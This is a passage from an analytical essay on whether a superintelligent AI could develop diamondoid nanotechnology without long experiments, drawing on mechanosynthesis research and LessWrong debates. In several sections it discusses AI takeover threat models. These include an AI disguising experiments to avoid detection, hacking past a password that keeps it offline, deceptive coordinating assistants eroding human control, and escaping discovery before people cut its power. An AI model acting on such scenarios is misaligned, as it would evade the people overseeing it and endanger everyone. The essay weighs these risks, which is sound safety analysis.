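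Moriarty told titotal that his team gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few blurred images of the surface. They used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. When the tip loses its shape over silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas silicon mostly needs heating to about 1,200°C. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether a carbon pair had landed. The team switched to silicon and used a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth.

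titotal treats this as the kind of practical obstacle that a theorist easily misses. That is fair to the theorists, who had spent years on tools for a surface that the experimenters could not see. But Moriarty had warned of related problems four years earlier, because he knew the equipment. A superintelligence that had read the experimental literature would have had the same warnings.

The failure is little evidence about whether mechanosynthesis is possible, because the effort was small. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that its members contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year in total up to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, and it wanted between $1 million and $5 million. One team spent ten months on the hardest material. The episode does show that a large body of calculation had not brought anyone close to a working first step.

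titotal concluded in 2023 that the research was "fairly dead", and guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if it ever came. A LessWrong commenter replied that at least two private companies were still pursuing it. One of them was well advanced. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on the website of the chemist Damian Allis, he had joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, alongside two leading proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and it became CBN Nano Technologies. The field had left the journals, where titotal was looking for it.

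### Carbon on silicon

The company has since published the results that the 2023 essay found missing. They depend on inverting a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. The exact arrangement of the atoms at the end of the tip is unknown and can change during the work. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) made the moving part a flat patch of silicon crystal and stood tall molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts both as a tip that images the silicon and as a tool that reacts with it. The molecules are made by ordinary chemical synthesis, so their structure is known in advance.

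The main tool is an adamantane cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers remove the iodine with a voltage, line the tool up with its target, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together in tiny steps until something reacts. They first used the tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 overview from a cryonics publication.

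*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports the next step, placing carbon. The team worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero on silicon covered with hydrogen. They removed two hydrogen atoms to create a target, then put a pair of carbon atoms there in 184 of 197 attempts. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Freitas and Merkle are among the 47 authors, and the germanium tool is recognisably based on the one the two had simulated.

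These experiments answer Smalley's objection for at least one tool and one surface. They also help show how far calculation can be trusted. The carbon pair stays on the surface only if its bond to germanium breaks before its bond to silicon. Calculations on small model molecules put the germanium bond at 5.20 eV and the silicon bond at 5.14 eV, which slightly favors the silicon bond breaking first. In the laboratory, the germanium bond nearly always broke first. A simulation of the whole movement does reproduce the transfer, but a designer could not have predicted from the simple estimate whether it would work.

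The estimate was more useful in a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), in which Blue, Morin and colleagues used the same tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They reasoned that replacing the germanium with a carbon atom would hold the pair more tightly (5.49 eV by calculation), so that the tool would always remove silicon instead of leaving carbon behind. They made this change and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. A calculated difference of about 0.3 eV was enough to guide a working design, after experiments with the earlier tool had shown what needed changing.

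These results are far from a nanofactory. The work needs an ultra-high vacuum and extreme cold, each transfer uses up a tool, and the operators make one bond at a time. Errors also accumulate. Cowie and colleagues built two four-carbon chains side by side in four transfers, with success rates between 84% and 97%, which multiply to about 70% overall. Even at 97% per step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only about one time in twenty. The microscope shows the result of each step, so the operators can correct some mistakes. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom this way. Everyone who signed the papers works or has worked for the company, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private, so confirmation from another laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

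The results overturn titotal's description of the field more than the argument built on it. Placing a carbon pair was not too hard after all, partly because the researchers avoided diamond, much as Max H had said an engineer would avoid an intractable problem. But it still took years of laboratory work, which AI may shorten. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Such a system does the microscope operator's job but still needs the microscope.

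### Diamond against protein

Yudkowsky's plan starts with proteins and ends with machines made of harder material. In an exchange with titotal, he defended this by arguing that biology is weak because "static cling" holds much of it together, whereas designed machines could have dense, strong bonds throughout, as diamond does. He argued that evolution could not find such designs even if they are physically possible, because it proceeds by small mutations that each have to work, and loosely held structures are much easier to change a little at a time. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which engineers can build but evolution has great difficulty producing.

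titotal objected first to the wording. A protein's backbone is a chain of strong covalent bonds, the same general kind as in diamond, and the weaker forces only hold the chain in its folded shape. Heat can unfold a protein without breaking the chain, and the protein often folds up again as it cools. titotal even offered a corrected version of Yudkowsky's argument, which says that proteins have weak links and a diamond-like machine would not. Yudkowsky thought the extra chemistry added nothing to the point about danger.

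Their real disagreement is about stiffness. titotal argues that enzymes, which are proteins, can speed up reactions in cells because they bend, and that a rigid machine would lose this ability. titotal also blames stiffness for the failure of attempts to build machines from diamond. Moriarty's account only partly supports this. Diamond's hardness did make the microscope tip difficult to repair, but nobody got far enough to find out whether a finished machine would be too rigid. In the silicon experiments, a rigid cage helped keep the carbon pointing at its target, and Cowie and colleagues list sideways flexing of the tool as one possible cause of errors.

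Those experiments, however, took place at temperatures so low that atoms hardly move. At room temperature everything on this scale shakes violently, and water and air react with exposed bonds. *Mechanosynthesis* argues that a product need not work under the conditions in which it was made, since computer chips are made in vacuum chambers and used in ordinary rooms. This is a good reply for a factory that stays in a laboratory, but not for machines that have to copy themselves outdoors, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, because each machine is both the factory and the product.

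### The ship and its boilers

On LessWrong, one reader of titotal's essay on nanobots replied that a superintelligence would not need diamondoid machines, because engineered organisms would be dangerous enough. Another reader objected to this change of argument with a story. Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are going to explode. Bob, who knows about boilers, shows that they are fine. Alice then says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but her listeners should now be somewhat less confident that the ship will sink.

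A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the story leaves out the saboteur. The original claim, the defender said, was that someone clever wanted to sink the ship, and exploding boilers were just one answer to people who kept asking how, so refuting that example barely weakens the claim. The critic answered that if the ten clearest ways to sink the ship all turned out to be impossible, everyone would worry less, so ruling out one must reduce the worry somewhat. In the same discussion, titotal said that the essay had examined one proposed method and was never meant as a conclusive refutation of AI risk.

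Both sides can be right that ruling out the nanotechnology plan lowers a superintelligence's chance of victory and still disagree about how much. Suppose a superintelligence had ten independent routes to victory, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%, and removing a route lowers this only to 87%. With three routes, removing one lowers it from 49% to 36%. Yudkowsky's defenders think there are very many routes, so losing one barely changes their estimate. But the routes are not independent. If this plan fails because nobody can develop the technology without long experiments, every other plan that relies on an undeveloped technology becomes less likely to work for the same reason, while a plan that uses existing technology is unaffected.

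## Can thinking replace experiments?

An AI may fail to work something out because it lacks computing power or because it lacks information. A better algorithm can make up for a slow computer, but it can't supply a fact that is nowhere in the data. As titotal points out, even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation would not give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon. The gap also depends on the lump's impurities, its temperature and pressure, and whether its atoms form a regular crystal, all of which somebody has to measure.

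### A password and a cat

titotal illustrates the lack of information with a password. An employee of an AI company chats with a new model for a week. The same employee has set a password of at most ten characters that keeps the model off the internet. With a month of computing time and nothing but the chat log, could the model get the password right on its first guess?

titotal counts roughly 10^14 possible passwords made of letters and numbers. That figure fits lower-case letters only (26^10 is about 1.4 × 10^14). Adding the ten digits gives 36^10, or about 3.7 × 10^15. The model could do far better than a random guess, because people prefer memorable passwords and lists of leaked ones are available. It could give each candidate a probability and adjust it as the chat went on, for example by favouring English words if the employee seemed to be a native speaker.

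But each adjustment requires an estimate of how likely this employee would be to write a given message if the password were, say, a pet's name. titotal argues that this requires modelling a brain. Even if a brain were just 100 billion switches, and only 1% of them could differ from a known template, there would be 2^1,000,000,000 possible brains. A bad day at work or the weather might also have affected the message.

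This count has the same weakness as the count of the wave function. A guesser only has to rank passwords, not list every brain. Guessing is hard because the chat contains so little information about the password. If the employee had generated it at random, the chat would contain none, and no amount of intelligence would improve the odds.

In titotal's other version, the model finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. Someone else named the cat before the employee's family adopted it, so the name has almost nothing to do with the employee's character. The model could only try a popular name. One question to the employee's parents would probably reveal the answer, so a simple observation can be more useful than any amount of thought.

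One LessWrong reader replied that passwords are easier to guess than titotal assumes. The reader had tried to guess about ten in a lifetime and got two right on the first attempt. They admitted that people mostly tell such stories when they succeed, but added that an AI could be selective too, since it might need only one important password somewhere to be predictable. Another reader objected to the condition that the model may use only the chat log, because computer systems are full of bugs and an AI would look for another way in. titotal agreed that hacking would be the smarter method, and said the example was only meant to show a task that an AI would want to do but couldn't.

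In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger used pinball to make a related argument from chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If every bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom becomes more than two centimetres after twelve bounces. No realistic measurement is precise enough to predict a long game. This matters for any plan that relies on predicting the weather months ahead, but less for engineering, because engineers can avoid chaotic designs or correct errors as they arise, as a pinball player does with the flippers.

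### Delay, mistakes and discovery

titotal expects the need for experiments to hinder an AI takeover in three ways, starting with delay. A plan that worked by calculation alone might take days or weeks. If the first batch of proteins failed, though, the AI would need a laboratory to find out why, along with staff and a convincing cover story. A nanofactory would speed up the experiments, but that is no help to an AI that is still trying to build one. Delay would not stop an AI from becoming superintelligent within a week. It would separate that event from the moment the AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and in the meantime people could study the AI and other companies could build rivals to it.

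Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, concludes that an AI would need 30 years or more to develop something truly new. It notes that Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but had decades of aviation to draw on. The Wright brothers took 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. LEDs needed at least 30 years to go from experiments to useful lighting.

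These histories give a poor estimate of the minimum time, since they include years when few people were working on the problem or nobody would pay for it. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, which made it look feasible.

titotal also expects mistakes, because a plan based on approximations can go wrong however intelligent the planner is. A janitor might notice something odd and report it, or a weapon might go off early because of some unforeseen chemistry. In an ordinary research programme a failure is a lesson. In a secret attack it may be the end of the plan, so a fast takeoff leaves the least room for error.

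The third effect, discovery, is the most important in titotal's view. Each experiment gives people another chance to notice what the AI is doing, and once they notice, they can cut the power or bomb its data centres. So titotal suggests monitoring for AI experiments, perhaps with the help of other AIs. If each experiment carried an independent 1% risk of exposure, an AI would get through 100 of them unnoticed about 37% of the time. If the risk were 0.1%, it would do so about 90% of the time.

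So a lot depends on whether the experiments look suspicious. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an earlier LessWrong essay, argues that an AI couldn't easily disguise its research as something else, because it can't learn about nanomachines from unrelated experiments. But the AI might not need a disguise, because a company was already placing atoms with microscopes for its own reasons. An AI that helped such a company would get the results without a secret laboratory.

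### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that experiments can be a bottleneck. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour.

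Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 2/3 and s = 10, as in the shopping trip, the whole project goes 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 3 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is too pessimistic, because a clever enough mind would also shorten the time spent on experiments. It might realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several into one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. It could build equipment that does experiments faster. It could also take its ten best guesses and design a device that works whichever of them is true.

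Human scientists use all of these techniques, but it is harder to say how far they go with a device that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping took place in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. But biologists could already read DNA when the project began. They needed to do it far more often and more cheaply, and they could check the output as they went. The project is good evidence that people can speed up a process that already works, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to get a new one working.

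Their other main case is general relativity. They write that Einstein's theory went eight years without a test on new data, and that this did no harm because the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The figure of eight years appears to be an error. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and astronomers measured the bending of starlight three and a half years later, during the eclipse of May 1919. The eclipse came eight years after 1911, when Einstein published a prediction of the bending that was half the correct value. He corrected it by improving the theory, without any new measurement, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had built a device using the 1911 figure would have built it wrong.

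Relativity is also an unusually favourable case because the theory has almost no adjustable numbers, so a single old anomaly could test it severely. A nanomachine designer already has the law, the Schrödinger equation, but needs to know what it implies for thousands of particular arrangements of atoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers put much more thought into space probes than into software, because they can't easily repair a probe after launch. But the engineers also test the parts on the ground. *Making Nanobots* makes the same point about circuit boards, which often work the first time because their chips are already thoroughly understood. Nanomachines have no such stock of well-understood parts. Designing for every possibility also has limits, because a machine with ten uncertain features and three possibilities for each would have to cope with 59,049 combinations.

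A designer can reduce this number by allowing generous margins. A commenter under the same essay quoted Drexler's remark that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Drexler adds that even now nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel from physical law. Engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks. Margins let them use rough values, but those values still come from experiments.

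In his reply to *Making Nanobots*, Yudkowsky wrote that people told him in 2008 that not even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, though he had claimed only that it could solve specially chosen cases. AlphaFold, which was nowhere near superintelligent, later predicted the structures of natural proteins in general. Its success shows that a shortcut can exist even when an exact calculation is difficult. But AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments, so it doesn't show that thought can replace them.

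### Ten thousand engineers and a billion years

The longest argument about this was in the comments on titotal's essay on nanobots. One commenter, who runs a molecular nanotechnology company, agreed with titotal that simulations rarely matched experiments, and said that getting started would take years of laboratory work, whether a human or a machine did it.

Another commenter responded by imagining 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, who have a billion years to think. They get 10^30 computer operations in total and effectively no useful experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and thought a superintelligence might be more capable still. If the world has about ten million researchers, all of them together would need about a million years to match the team's thinking time.

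The company founder answered "No, absolutely not", and gave a counterexample. Someone holds up a number of fingers behind their back, and the team has a billion years to decide on one guess. The extra time doesn't help because, as with the cat's name, the team has no information about the answer. But the behaviour of atoms follows from an equation that the team knows, so thinking could bring them closer to the answer.

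The founder's better question was how the team would know that its model was right. Exact simulations would take too much computation to use as a check. The team could compare the model with published results, but some of those are wrong, and very many models would fit the rest about equally well. None of the published results would cover the machines the team wanted to build.

A commenter under *Making Nanobots* suggested some partial answers: checking a fast simulation against a slower one that is known to be accurate, proving limits on its error, or testing it on well-measured quantities such as how water heats up. Checking one calculation against another can work, as it did when the recheck of the cytochrome P450 energies revealed errors. The team could also keep to designs for which every method gives the same answer by a wide margin. It is unknown whether enough such designs exist to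 make a whole nanofactory, and the 40% is no more based on calculation than the flat refusal is.

Some of the founder's technical claims were wrong. One was that DFT "utterly ignores exchange correlation terms" and so can't describe van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between molecules that matter a great deal in nanomachines. DFT's approximate functionals exist to describe exchange and correlation between electrons. The simplest functionals do miss the long-range attraction, but chemists had been adding corrections for years. The founder also said that the accurate methods, whose computing time grows as N^7, could handle nothing bigger than helium, but chemists regularly use such methods on molecules with a dozen or more atoms.

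The commenter who had proposed the 10,000 engineers thought the same team, given every book from 1900 and a lot of video of the world, could probably reinvent nearly all of today's technology at the first attempt, with plenty of over-engineering. The founder called this hindsight. We know that aeroplanes and rockets are possible because someone built them, and a list of successful inventions leaves out the ideas that looked equally good in 1900 and never worked.

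They also disagreed about how much computing is realistic. The founder noted that 10^30 operations would take the largest supercomputer about 30,000 years, and that an AI in hiding could obtain far less computing than that. The other commenter meant the figure as a rough guess at the computing that would go into making a powerful AI. An AI working in secret would not get a large share of that, though one whose developers wanted to use it for chemistry might.

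### Automated laboratories

If some experiments are unavoidable, the delay depends on how quickly an AI could do them. Self-driving laboratories combine robots with software that chooses the next experiment from the results so far. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a case in which robots made metal alloy powders and the team tested 30 catalysts in two hours. The researchers could also edit the software's model by hand to add what they knew about the chemistry.

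In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons between a self-driving laboratory and a reference method. In the median comparison, the reference method needed six times as many experiments to reach the same result. But the most common reference method was choosing experiments at random, which no competent chemist does, so the advantage over people is probably smaller. Many of the studies also replayed old data instead of running new experiments.

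Measured time savings are more modest. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes a robotic system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand. In another project, AI and automated testing shortened a round of protein engineering from 6–12 months to 6 months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Other projections for self-driving laboratories go as high as a 100-fold speedup, but these come from multiplying expected gains together.

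If thinking takes up two thirds of a ten-year research programme, an AI that thought instantly would finish it in three years and four months. If the AI also needed only a sixth of the experiments, it would finish in under seven months, which is fast enough for some versions of a fast takeoff. Both assumptions about the AI are generous, but the example shows that a need for experiments doesn't by itself imply a delay of decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle position, predicting a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with smaller gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

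Present systems mostly search a space that people have already defined. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their usual aims as exploring such a space efficiently, optimising some property within it, or learning to predict results. A laboratory that mixes and tests catalysts can't turn itself into an inverted microscope, which somebody had to invent before anyone could use it to place carbon atoms. Automation also changes an AI's risk of being caught. The AI would need fewer human helpers who might become suspicious, but the equipment would keep a record of everything it did.

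### A trial with novices

An AI without robots has to work through people, as in Yudkowsky's plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

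Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (5.2% and 6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of significance, and the AI group got further through most procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The models' recommendations for materials were often wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

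The popularity of videos suggests that some of what novices lack, such as knowing how to handle the equipment, is hard to convey in text. That supports titotal's view that knowledge and practice are different. But the trial can't settle what stronger systems could do. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Better models also make fewer wrong recommendations, and AI has improved a lot since the mid-2025 models used in the trial. The trial also tested beginners on established procedures, whereas a superintelligence might hire experts or control robots, and might be inventing something new.

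### Takeover without new science

Many of titotal's critics think the question of invention is a distraction, because an AI might be able to take over without new technology. Commenters pointed out that lethal weapons already exist, and that armies may hand control of more of them to AI, especially in wartime. One commenter, who expects AI to progress gradually, had become less sure that pausing its development was a good idea, because superintelligence might then arrive in a world already full of robots and autonomous weapons.

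However, an AI that killed everyone with existing weapons would lose the people who make its chips and supply its power, as *Making Nanobots* notes. *Contra EY* adds that even a pencil depends on a supply chain with millions of workers, and it predicted in 2022 that robots would not be able to replace them for at least 30 years. Robots have advanced quickly since then, but an AI that wanted to survive would still have to wait until they could run the economy. Nanotechnology mattered in Yudkowsky's plan partly because it would remove this wait.

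Some critics replied that an AI doesn't need a perfect plan. The chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen doesn't play perfectly, but he would still beat almost anyone. titotal answered a similar argument by saying that some things are impossible for any intelligence. If someone proposed that an AI in a box could kill everyone within a minute with a burst of gamma rays, and a physicist showed that it couldn't, saying that the AI would think of something else wouldn't answer the physicist's objection.

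Chess also provides evidence about how far skill can make up for a weak position. In another LessWrong discussion, a critic noted that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, could not reliably beat the critic when it started without its queen. Programmers have since built LeelaQueenOdds specifically to play without a queen, and it does much better than Stockfish. So skill can overcome a larger handicap than Stockfish's results suggested, at least when a program is trained for that handicap. But a chess program knows the rules exactly and can easily play millions of practice games. An AI planning a takeover has neither advantage, and titotal's password example illustrates this lack of information.

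The argument about gradual dependence avoids most of these difficulties. One commenter imagined a world in which everybody has AI assistants as capable as the best human experts. If the assistants were deceptive and could coordinate, which might be easy for copies of the same system, people could slowly lose control while strong economic incentives kept them from giving the assistants up. The commenter who had proposed the 10,000 engineers took a similar view, and thought that weaker AIs would make people obsolete before any superintelligence had to invent nanotechnology. In that world, people would run the experiments and build the robots themselves, openly and for profit, so a search for secret laboratories would find nothing and the AIs would lose little by waiting.
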